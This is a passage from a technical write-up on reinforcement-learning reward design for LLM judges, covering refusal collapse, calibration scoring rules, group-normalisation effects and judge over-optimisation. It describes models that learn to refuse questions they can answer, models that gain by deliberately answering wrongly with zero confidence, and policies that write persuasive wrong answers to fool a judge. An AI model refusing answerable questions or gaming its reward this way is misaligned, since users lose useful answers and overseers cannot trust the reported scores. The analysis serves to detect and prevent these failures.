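Both contain the saturation factor $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and nearly zero when it almost never answers.

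A model that starts out answering 88% of questions has $v_0 = 2$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the KL penalty pulls it back with a force of 0.0005 when $v$ has fallen to 0. At $v = -10$, the model answers one question in 22,000 and has drifted six times as far from $v_0$, but the pull is about 900 times weaker. Over the same range, the reward's push towards answering easy questions shrinks by a factor of about 5,500.

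In this analysis, collapse requires three conditions together:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The model chooses whether to decline during training, as one of the actions it samples.
- Different questions share a limited internal signal, so that a push against answering hard questions also lowers $v$ for easy ones.

If each question had its own separate $v$, training with a weak KL penalty would settle close to the correct threshold.

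The collapse is not visible in the reward curve. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half, with $\lambda = 4.5$. Answering everything earns −1.475 on average, declining everything earns 0, and the best policy, answering only the easy half, earns 0.225. A model that goes from answering everything to declining everything therefore makes 87% of the possible gain in reward. Che and colleagues prove that the average reward rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/t$ in training time $t$, which looks like ordinary learning with diminishing returns. Meanwhile, coverage, the share of questions the model answers, falls towards zero.

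They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with trivia questions. The model's first token had to be "answer" or "refuse". On 500 questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the team forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a test batch was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control.

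Collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. Its median then recovered to 1.0, but its average reached only 0.65. Other teams have trained models to abstain without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything probably didn't lose reward on those teams' data, so the first condition wasn't met.

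### From abstaining to judging

The experiments were on answering models, so applying this result to judges is an analogy, but the mathematics carries over well. Let $q$ be the probability that an item is serious, given what the judge can detect. Under a match reward, flagging the item earns $q$ on average and passing it earns $1-q$. The difference, $2q - 1$, equals $m(q)$ with $\lambda = 1$. Passing an item corresponds to declining to answer, and the threshold for flagging is one half.

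The first condition is then that flagging everything earns less reward than passing everything, which is true whenever fewer than half the items are serious. The second condition also holds, because the judge samples its verdict. Balancing the classes makes the average $q$ exactly one half, so the first condition no longer holds. This agrees with the readmission results, where the model nearly stopped flagging without balancing and recovered with it.

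The third condition is less certain. A judge that reasons at length can find different grounds for flagging different items, so training it not to flag one item may have little effect on others. In the trivia experiments, the model decided on its first token, without reasoning. An imbalanced dataset caused no collapse in the contract task, which suggests that a judge is safe from collapse when the text makes the classes easy to tell apart. But a match reward can reduce a judge's reasoning to a few empty phrases, which makes the judge much more like the trivia model.

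The readmission result doesn't prove that saturation was the cause, because a reward for plain accuracy favours under-flagging anyway. Copying the control run would be a better test. A developer could remove the reward signal from harmless items, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the judge still flags the serious items it can recognise. Measuring the reward and KL gradients separately would show whether they disappear together.

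### Reporting a probability and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose leaving the cut-off out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence $c$, and the developer chooses a cut-off for $c$ only at deployment. A judge would report the probability that an item is serious, and the operator would decide whether to flag it.

The reward for the report has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest probability earns the highest expected score. The Brier score, written as a reward, is $1-(y-c)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is $q$, the expected reward changes with $c$ at the rate

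$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-(y-c)^2\big] = 2(q-c).$$

This is positive when $c$ is too low, negative when $c$ is too high, and zero at $c=q$. It has no saturation factor, so its magnitude is largest when $c$ is furthest from $q$.

A reward can look like a calibration term without being a proper scoring rule. Yuan and colleagues trained a fact-checking judge with a bonus of $0.15c$ for a correct verdict and a penalty of $0.10c$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the judge's stated confidence. If the verdict has probability $q$ of being correct, the expected value is $c\,(0.25q - 0.10)$, which is linear in $c$. The best report is therefore 1 if $q$ is above 40%, and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier verdict has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so a judge that picks it maximizes its expected reward by always reporting full confidence.

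When a model answers a question and rates its own confidence, it can also affect $y$. A calibrated model that is right 20% of the time earns an expected 0.84 from the Brier reward, but it could earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. A bonus for correct answers fixes this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a bonus of 1, and the trained models were better calibrated with little loss of accuracy. Che and colleagues recommend a bonus above 1, because at exactly 1 the incentive to improve disappears on questions the model almost always gets wrong.

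The logarithmic score is also proper, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that its unlimited penalties can make deliberate errors score higher than honest attempts, even with the bonus. With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt at the 20% question scores about −0.30 on average under the logarithmic score, compared with 0 for a deliberate error. A judge that reports only the probability that an item is serious avoids the problem under either score, because the reference label alone determines $y$.

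In the trivia experiments, the repair raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 0.47 to about 0.8 and its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.69. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.94. However, these experiments used a small added network to read confidence from the model's internal state, whereas most judges write their ratings as text. A written rating is a sampled token, so training has almost no effect on a rating that the judge almost never writes, and a saturation factor returns.

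*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward only for correct maths answers, and the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Adding a Brier term to the reward helps, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the same model still kept to a small set of high confidence values. It rarely gave low values early in training, so it had little chance to learn when to use them.

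Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used a proper score on an actual judge. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rated maths and coding answers from 0 to 10, but the labels were only "correct" or "incorrect". The team avoided squared error because it often pushes ratings to the extremes. That is surprising, since squared error is the Brier score. Group normalisation may be responsible, as it can make overconfident reports pay even under a proper score. They used a logarithmic score instead and converted each rating $v$ to a probability,

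$$\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v,$$

which keeps the logarithm within bounds. The conversion stretches the scale a little, because an answer with an 80% chance of being correct should get 8.75 instead of 8.

Before training, the judge rated nearly everything highly. Afterwards, it separated correct and incorrect answers much more clearly. But when the team added coding problems, many ratings bunched near 5 and some responses hit the length limit. The team then doubled the limit, enlarged the batches, removed the hardest problems and added a small reward for varied output. Because they made these changes together, the benefit of each is unknown.

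A 5 is the honest rating when the judge can't tell whether an answer is correct. Likewise, if 10% of items are serious and the judge can't distinguish them from harmless ones, it should give every item a 10% probability of being serious. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but it doesn't give the judge information it lacks.

Choosing the cut-off later also takes some labelled data. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested a commercial model, trained with reinforcement learning to return calibrated probabilities, on 44 benchmarks of failures such as sycophancy and prompt injection. On the median benchmark, the model gave a random failure a higher probability than a random non-failure 89% of the time. But its average probability often didn't match the actual share of failures, so a cut-off of 0.5 worked poorly on some benchmarks. Choosing the cut-off from ten labelled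 items helped where the model had flagged too few items, but lowered F1 slightly (by 0.025) on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

### What to log during training

The average reward can rise throughout a collapse, so a developer needs to log at least the histogram of ratings, the share at or above the cut-off, and the error rate for each class. The table shows what these measurements would look like if 10% of items were serious.

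| Judge | Histogram | Share flagged | Serious items missed | False alarms among harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed low | One pile below the cut-off | Near 0% | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| Collapsed high | One pile above the cut-off | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| One rating per side | Two spikes | May be about right | May be low | May be low |
| Flags 10% at random | May look healthy | 10% | 90% | 10% |

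Developers should start plotting the histogram before training, because ratings may already be bunched. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, three of them specialised, on a ten-point scale. The better answer in a pair nearly always got a high score, often above 8, and the worse one scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the better answer strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs.

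Entropy, which measures how evenly a judge spreads its verdicts, summarises the histogram in one number. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports it alongside consistency, because a judge that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. That judge has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits its verdicts evenly between two options has 1 bit. The right value depends on how the labels are distributed. If 10% of items are serious, a perfect judge has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a value near 1 would also be a warning.

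Counting how often a grader gives each verdict can reveal a collapse that overall agreement hides. Bin Safi compared graders that decided whether a model had complied with harmful requests. On one set of 900 responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time but never used the "comply" label, which the reference judge had used 128 times. Most of the responses were refusals, and the Llama model labeled enough of them correctly to look reliable. It had no special training as a grader, so this failure can occur without reinforcement learning.

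Bin Safi turns this into a check that needs no human labels. It treats a grader as suspect if the grader uses a label at most a third as often as another grader does, provided the other grader applies that label to at least 10% of the same items. A later version makes the comparison with the grader that uses the label second most often, and ignores graders that agree with the reference judge no more often than they would by always choosing the most common label. This prevents one grader that overuses a label from making the others look collapsed. The check doesn't work for very rare labels. In one of the four sets, no grader used "comply" for more than 8.6% of responses, so the check gave no result.

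Measuring the error rate for each class requires reference labels, with enough of them in the rare class. If 10% of items are serious, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 serious items, so one more miss raises the miss rate by about five percentage points. Oversampling serious items for the test set makes that rate more precise, but the developer then has to reweight the results to estimate the share of items flagged in the real mix.

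## Penalising errors on both sides of a rating scale

Error rates for each class show which mistake a judge makes too often, but the operator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. At a complaints desk, for example, a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a miss leaves a serious complaint unread.

### Two costs and one threshold

Let a false alarm cost $c_{\text{FA}}$, a miss cost $c_{\text{miss}}$ and a correct verdict cost nothing. If a complaint has probability $p$ of being serious, flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$ on average and passing it costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

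$$p > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a false flag and 4 for a missed serious complaint, the threshold for flagging is 0.2. A complaint with a 30% chance of being serious is worth flagging, even though it is probably harmless. For 100 such complaints, the expected penalty is 70 if all are flagged and 120 if all are passed. A match reward penalises both errors equally, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

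A bonus for correct verdicts can unintentionally shift the threshold, which depends only on the difference in reward between a right and a wrong verdict on the same item. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1, a false alarm −1 and a miss −4. A miss is then 5 points worse than the right verdict and a false alarm 2 points worse, so the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. To keep it at 0.2 with the same bonus, the developer would have to set the reward to 0 for a false alarm and −3 for a miss.

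### How group normalisation cancels the penalties

Getting these numbers right may make no difference under GRPO. Take a serious complaint on which six of the judge's eight verdicts are right. If each right verdict earns +1 and each miss −4, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 2.165, so the advantages are

$$\text{right: } \frac{1+0.25}{2.165} = +0.577, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{-4+0.25}{2.165} = -1.732.$$

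A plain match reward of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages, and so would a penalty of −400. Wrong verdicts on a serious item are all misses, and those on a harmless item are all false alarms, so each group contains at most two different rewards. Normalisation removes the size of the gap between them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, states more generally that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the normalised advantages unchanged.

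The judge then learns the wrong threshold. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the size of GRPO's update is governed by the factor $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is the same for $k$ right answers as for $k$ wrong ones. Now take a set of complaints that the judge can't tell apart, a share $p$ of them serious. If it flags a complaint in $k$ of $G$ samples, the update makes flagging more likely when the label is "serious" and less likely, by the same amount, when it is "harmless". The average push towards flagging is

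$$(2p-1)\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The costs have dropped out, and flags become more common only if $p$ is above 0.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push would be

$$\big[p\,c_{\text{miss}} - (1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}\big]\,\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2},$$

which changes sign at the intended threshold. For complaints that are 30% likely to be serious, with costs of 1 and 4, the bracket is +0.5, whereas $2p-1$ is −0.4. Group normalisation therefore trains the judge to pass complaints that the developer wants it to flag.

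The cancellation is complete only when a group has two distinct reward values. If the reward also includes a format score, or the judge can send a case to a human, some of the intended penalty ratio remains.

A judge that reports probabilities has a related problem. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to forecast real events and analysed how reward normalisation affects its reports. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's sampled reports if $k$ happens. In large groups, dividing by $\sigma_k$ trains the model towards probabilities proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$ instead of $q_k$.

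Suppose a complaint has a 30% chance of being serious and the judge's reports cluster around 0.25. Under the Brier score, its rewards vary about three times as much when the complaint turns out to be serious. The effective target is then

$$\frac{0.3/3}{0.3/3 + 0.7} = 0.125,$$

so training lowers a report that it should raise, and takes it below the 0.2 at which the operator would flag the complaint. In the forecasting experiments, dividing by the standard deviation steadily worsened the reported probabilities under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, while the model picked the right outcome about as often. Bereket and Leskovec add that the bias becomes more extreme as the model becomes more overconfident.

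### The same effect in models that can decline

Che and colleagues found a matching result for models that can decline to answer and lose $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. When such a model answers rarely, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Normalisation therefore replaces the chosen penalty with a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 0.5.

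With $\lambda = 4.5$, the threshold drops from 82% to 50%. The penalty was supposed to discourage guessing on the questions that fall between those two values. Exact calculations for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9 all showed the same effect, as did tests of a small trainable gate on real trivia questions.

When the model answers more often, a group can contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals together, and the penalty has an effect again. On the questions between 50% and 82%, training therefore pushes the model to answer more when it answers rarely and less when it answers often. The model settles at an answer rate of roughly one in $G$, so the group size determines how often it guesses. A judge with two verdicts lacks this protection because its groups never contain a third reward value, so the penalties cancel however often it flags.

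### Restoring the cost ratio

A developer can restore the ratio by changing the normalisation, weighting the advantages or changing the mix of training items. The table compares the advantages when six of eight verdicts are right and the penalty for a wrong verdict is 4 on a serious item and 1 on a harmless one.

| Method | Serious item: right, wrong | Harmless item: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, −1.73 |
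| Subtract the mean, don't divide | +1.00, −3.00 | +0.25, −0.75 |
| Standard GRPO, then class weights of 4 and 1 | +2.31, −6.93 | +0.58, −1.73 |

Dropping the division is the simplest change. Bay and Yearick prove that the division is the only step in GRPO's normalisation that alters the objective, since subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each answer with the average of the others. Without the division, however, the judge learns more slowly from items it nearly always gets wrong. When one verdict in eight is right, GRPO's update is 66% as strong as when half are right, compared with 44% without the division. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while the version without the division stalled. A judge that has almost stopped flagging serious items might recover more slowly for the same reason, although a larger penalty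 for misses would partly offset this.

Another option is to divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. All items then share a divisor, so they keep their relative penalties, and the average size of an update doesn't change much when the developer adjusts those penalties. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group's influence is then proportional to its share of the reward variance in the batch. Under standard GRPO, every group with any variation has the same total influence.

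Class weights also work if the developer applies them after the group step. With weights of 4 and 1, the average push in the earlier example changes sign at $p = 0.2$, as intended. *JudgePanel* also weights its rewards after normalising them, then rescales the total over the batch. This rescaling doesn't undo the weights, because it multiplies every item by the same factor.

Sampling can have the same effect without changing the algorithm. If 10% of complaints are serious, making them 31% of the training items multiplies their odds by four, which gives the threshold of 0.2. An even split lowers it to 0.1. A developer who uses both the 31% mix and class weights of 4 and 1 would apply the adjustment twice, lowering the threshold to about 0.06. Discarding groups with tied rewards may also remove more items from one class than from the other, so a mix measured before this step may differ from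 the one the model trains on.

The categories used for balancing have to match the errors that matter. *FairJudge* used topic, difficulty and winner to select about 7,900 comparisons from 100,000. The share of hard comparisons rose from 6.1% to 16.8%, but ties still made up only 3.9%. A developer training a judge to rate items would need to balance the rating levels, or at least the two sides of the cut-off.

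Discarding tied groups and sampling replacements is a common way to save computation, but it doesn't restore the penalties. Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the reward's expected effect on training per answer generated.

### What changes on a ten-point scale

With a rating scale, a judge can over-rate and under-rate the same item, so a single group can contain both errors. Suppose the reference label is 6 and the judge's ratings are 4, 6 and 8. If the penalty is 1 per point of error, the advantages are −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. If the penalty for under-rating is three times as large, they become −1.34, +1.07 and +0.27. The heavier penalty still affects the advantages after normalisation because the group also contains an over-rating. If all the ratings are at or below the label, normalisation cancels the factor of three, as before.

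The reward must also specify how the penalty grows with the distance between the judge's rating and the label. This affects which rating earns the highest expected reward when the judge is unsure, for example when a set of complaints look alike to it but 60% are labelled 2 and the other 40% are labelled 9.

| Reward | Best rating | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 | The most likely label |
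| Absolute error | 2 | The median |
| Squared error | 4.8 | The mean |
| Squared error, under-rating three times as costly | 6.7 | A value above the mean |
| Absolute error, under-rating three times as costly | 9 | The 75th percentile |

Under absolute error, the average penalty is $0.4 \times 7 = 2.8$ for a rating of 2 and $0.6 \times 7 = 4.2$ for a 9. Tripling the penalty for under-rating raises the average for a 2 to 8.4, so 9 becomes the better choice. Squared error penalises large misses so heavily that it favours a compromise. If the judge must give whole numbers, the best compromise is 5, a rating that none of these complaints deserves.

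Asymmetric absolute error applies the flagging rule at every point on the scale. Raising a rating from $v$ to $v+1$ saves $c_{\text{under}}$ if the label is above $v$, and costs $c_{\text{over}}$ otherwise. The judge should therefore keep raising it as long as

$$P(y > v) > \frac{c_{\text{over}}}{c_{\text{over}} + c_{\text{under}}}.$$

With a penalty ratio of three, the best rating reaches 7 exactly when the chance that the label is 7 or more exceeds 25%. The same holds for a cut-off of 6 or 8, so the operator can move the cut-off without changing the ratio. With squared error, these complaints are rated 4.8, below a cut-off of 7, despite their 40% chance of being serious. That rating is still useful for ranking, since it places them above complaints that are certain to be a 2. But it also places them just below a complaint that is certain to be a 5, which may be much less urgent.

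These are the best ratings under the raw rewards, and group normalisation can change them. Suppose the judge gives half its samples a 3 and half a 5, and the reward is squared error. When the label is 2, a 5 earns 8 less than a 3. When the label is 9, it earns 20 more. On average, a 5 earns $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 8 = 3.2$ more. After normalisation, both gaps are the same size, so training favours the 3, which is the better rating for 60% of the complaints. In this case squared error pushes the judge towards the median, just as absolute error would. The threefold penalty fails in the same way if the judge samples only 2s and 9s, because training then favours the 2s.

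### The pull towards the middle

Rewards based on distance from the label favour middle scores when the judge is uncertain. If the labels are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the judge can't tell the items apart, always answering 5 has a mean absolute error of 2.5, while always answering 1 has an error of 4.5. Under an exact-match reward, every constant answer is right 10% of the time, so the middle has no advantage.

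A judge with partial information should also hedge. Under squared error, its best rating for an item is the average label of all items that look the same to it. These averages vary less than the labels. If the judge can explain half the variance of evenly spread labels, its best ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with 2.9 for the labels. Fewer items may then reach a high cut-off than are actually serious. The operator can lower the cut-off to compensate, but should base it on the distribution of the judge's ratings rather than that of the labels.

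Unequal penalties shift the best rating for an uncertain judge. If under-rating is penalised three times as heavily as over-rating and the labels are evenly spread, the best constant rating is 8. With a cut-off of 7, a judge with no information would flag everything. Doing so would be the right decision under those penalties, but the judge would be useless.

A mean error is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer compares it with the error of the best constant rating. An error of 0.7 would be excellent if the labels were evenly spread, but if 90% of the labels are 2 and 10% are 9, an evaluator can get the same error by always answering 2.

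### Linear rewards with a floor

*FairJudge* limits the pull towards the middle by giving no credit for distant ratings. Its reward for a single rating $v$ with reference label $y$ is

$$R = \max(0,\ 2 - |y - v|),$$

so an exact match earns 2, an error of one point earns 1 and anything further away earns nothing. For labels spread evenly from 1 to 10, always answering 5 earns 0.4 on average and always answering 1 earns 0.3. For the complaints labelled 2 or 9, a rating of 2 earns 1.2, a 9 earns 0.8 and a 5 earns nothing. The reward behaves like exact match with a little tolerance.

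The disadvantage of the floor is that it gives no guidance when a rating is off by more than one point. If the label is 9 and the judge's eight ratings are all between 2 and 6, they all earn 0, so the judge can't learn that 6 was closer. A wider window would help but would bring back some of the pull towards the middle. The floor seems best suited to a judge whose ratings are usually close already, and *FairJudge* applies it after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It uses this reward to teach a fast mode, which gives only a rating, to match the judge's longer written assessments.

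For comparisons, *FairJudge* gives a reward of 2 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 under its standard GRPO. Leaving out the reinforcement learning stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM from 76.83% to 74.50%. On the paper's own benchmark, macro-F1 fell from 67.63 to 59.69. In both tests the judge chooses between A, B and a tie, so the results show that the stage helped but not whether the rating reward did.

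Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DramaChain Bench*, use a similar formula that works differently in practice. Their team at Tencent trained judges to rate the storyboards, images and videos that AI systems produce for short dramas. The main part of the reward averages

$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat s - s^*|}{4}\right)$$

over many quality dimensions, where $s^*$ is the average human rating and $\hat s$ is the judge's expected rating, both from 1 to 5. The largest possible error is 4, so the floor never takes effect and the reward is simply absolute error. Smaller terms reward the right output format (with a weight of 0.2) and correctly locating and naming defects (0.3).

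On still images, the trained judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.955, compared with 0.937 for a prompted judge that could call measuring tools. On video clips, the figures were 0.851 and 0.800. These correlations compare averages for groups of outputs, so errors on individual items can cancel out. Before reinforcement learning, the judges also went through supervised fine-tuning with a score-regression objective, and Shi and colleagues don't report the effects of the two stages separately.

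A judge's ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings and still fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. Across the benchmark, the prompted judge's average ratings of models had a mean correlation of 0.918 with human ones. Yet it gave the synchronisation of sound and picture an average of 1.49, while people gave it 3.15. The benchmark treats 3.0 as the minimum for usable work, so the two averages would lead to opposite conclusions about that dimension.

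### REAL: a reward based on the expected rating

The rewards considered so far mostly score a rating that the judge has written. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, instead score the probabilities the judge assigns to all the possible ratings. After the judge has read an item $x$ and written its reasoning $c$, they compute its expected rating over the digits 0 to 9,

$$\hat y(x,c) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,\pi(k \mid x, c),$$

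where $\pi(k \mid x, c)$ is the probability of digit $k$. The reward is

$$r = -(\hat y - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log \pi(y^* \mid x, c),$$

where $y^*$ is the reference label. The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards the judge for giving the label itself a high probability. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$.

Suppose the label is 5 and the judge writes two different chains of reasoning. After the first, it gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, so its expected rating is 4.9. After the second, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected rating is 4.7. The most likely rating is 5 in both cases, so a reward based only on the final rating would be the same for both. The new reward is −0.115 for the first and −0.447 for the second, so the judge can learn which reasoning leads to a more confident correct rating.

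Ordinary policy gradients assume that the reward is fixed from outside. Here it depends on the judge's own weights, because changing them also changes $\hat y$ and $\pi(y^* \mid x,c)$. The full gradient has two parts:

$$\underbrace{r\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)}_{\text{reasoning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla r}_{\text{rating}}.$$

The reasoning part is normal reinforcement learning and makes reasoning with a high reward more likely. The rating part adjusts the digit probabilities directly, as supervised training would:

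$$\nabla r = -2(\hat y - y^*)\,\nabla \hat y + \lambda\,\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x,c).$$

In the example where the expected rating is 4.7, the distance term raises the internal score of digit 5 by 0.126, and the log-probability term raises it by 0.3. Each term lowers the score of digit 4 by the same amount.

For the reasoning part only, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average of the other rewards in the group from each reward, divide by the group's standard deviation and limit the result to between −1 and 1. Differences in penalty size can therefore still be lost in that part. They don't normalise the rating part, but they multiply it by a weight $\beta$, usually 0.01.

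The log-probability term could help a judge that has stopped using part of the scale. Suppose the judge gives digit 2 a probability of 0.999 and digit 9 only 0.001, but the label is 9. The judge will rarely write a 9, so a reward for written ratings will rarely have one to reinforce. The log-probability term works even if the judge never writes a 9, and it pushes the score of digit 9 up by almost 1 before multiplying by $\beta$. The distance term pushes it up by only 0.1, because its gradient shrinks with the digit's probability. This follows from the formula, but the published experiments don't test whether the log-probability term helps such a judge.

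The two terms work together best when labels are uncertain. For the complaints labelled 2 or 9, both terms reach their best value when the judge gives 2 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4. The expected rating is again 4.8, but the operator can also see a 40% chance that the complaint is serious and apply the cost rule to it. With the distance term alone, any probabilities that average 4.8 are equally good, including ones that put almost all the weight on 5. The probability distribution may still become too narrow in practice, since the judge's average uncertainty about its next token fell steadily during training.

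### REAL's results

Zhang and colleagues trained on Feedback Collection, a set of about 100,000 answers with detailed rubrics and ratings from GPT-4, so the labels are AI feedback. They started from judges they had already fine-tuned with methods that use the expected rating. RAFT minimises the squared error of that rating, and TRACT adds reasoning written by the model itself. Training a 7-billion-parameter judge with REAL took 200 steps and about 100 GPU-hours.

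The table gives Pearson correlations with the reference ratings, multiplied by 100. Of the four benchmarks, only Feedback Bench comes from the same source as the training data.

| Model | Training | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | TRACT | 93.9 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 52.1 | 63.2 |
| | Exact-match reward | 93.7 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
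| | REAL | 93.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | TRACT | 94.9 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| | Exact-match reward | 94.0 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| | REAL | 92.0 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | RAFT | 85.4 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| | REAL | 91.1 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 71.0 |

REAL did best on every benchmark outside the training source. On Feedback Bench, which shares that source, it was slightly worse than TRACT for the Mistral judge (93.2 against 93.9) and 2.9 points worse for the smaller Qwen3 judge. REAL may therefore not help a developer whose cases closely resemble the training data.

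The 32-billion-parameter result also looks less decisive by another measure. On FLASK, the untrained model ranked answers slightly better than the version trained with REAL, with a Spearman correlation of 60.4 against 58.6. On a newer test, ArenaHard 2.0, the Mistral judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 81 of 750 answers from o4-mini (11%), up from 71 with TRACT.

### Where the gain comes from

Changing the shape of the reward alone did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues also trained the Mistral judge with squared error on its single most likely rating, and the average barely changed. The table compares that result with other versions of the reward.

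| Reward for the Mistral judge | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| None (TRACT, the starting point) | 63.2 |
| Squared error on the most likely rating | 63.4 |
| Exact match | 64.1 |
| Squared error on the expected rating | 66.0 |
| Log-probability of the label | 66.3 |
| REAL without the rating part of the gradient | 67.3 |
| REAL | 67.9 |

According to the paper, changing the penalty for wrong ratings had little effect because the fine-tuned judge already gave the right rating in many samples, and those samples all earned the same reward. This explanation may apply less to a ten-point scale or a weaker starting model, where the judge would make more errors of different sizes.

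The log-probability reward, which Zhang and colleagues reimplemented from an earlier method called JEPO, does not account for the distance between ratings. It still reached 66.3, slightly more than squared error on the expected rating. Most of the gain over exact match therefore seems to come from scoring the judge's probabilities, and combining the two terms adds a little more.

Dropping the rating part of the two-part gradient lowered the average by only 0.6 points, so the reward appears to matter much more than this extra term, although the paper calls the two-part gradient essential too. The number of samples also mattered more than the extra term. The average was 63.7 with four lines of reasoning per item and 67.9 with sixteen.

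Correlation may be the wrong basis for choosing these settings if the judge needs a cut-off, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change it. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the rating part from 0.01 to 1, the average correlation fell from 67.9 to 66.7, but the mean absolute error improved from 0.697 to 0.677. A developer who needs accurate ratings might prefer the higher weight, but would still have to measure misses and false alarms at the intended cut-off, because the paper doesn't report them.

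## What happens when the trained judge supplies the reward

A judge whose ratings are accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate, because the answering model changes in response to it. The model writes more of whatever the judge rates highly, including some answers that aren't good. The usual result is over-optimisation, in which the judge's ratings keep rising while the real quality of the answers improves at first and then falls.

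### How quality falls while the reward rises

Suppose a judge gives correct answers an average reward of 0.90, plainly wrong answers 0.10 and persuasive wrong answers 0.95. At first, the answering model rarely writes persuasive wrong answers.

| Stage | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Middle | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.905 |
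| Late | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.95 |

Early in training, a correct answer earns 0.39 more reward than the average, and a persuasive wrong answer earns 0.44 more. Both gradually replace plainly wrong answers, so accuracy rises. By the middle stage, the plainly wrong answers are gone. A correct answer now earns slightly less than the average, and accuracy starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. Group normalisation can turn even a 0.05 difference in reward into a full-sized update.

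The decline depends on the judge rating some kind of wrong answer above ordinary correct ones. If persuasive wrong answers scored 0.85, training would eventually favor correct answers. But on questions the model can't solve, a persuasive wrong answer only has to score higher than other wrong answers to be reinforced, and the model could carry that habit over to questions it can solve.

### A mathematics test with known answers

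Over-optimisation can be detected only with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the reference answers out of the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge had no special training for the task, so this was direct RLAIF. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour.

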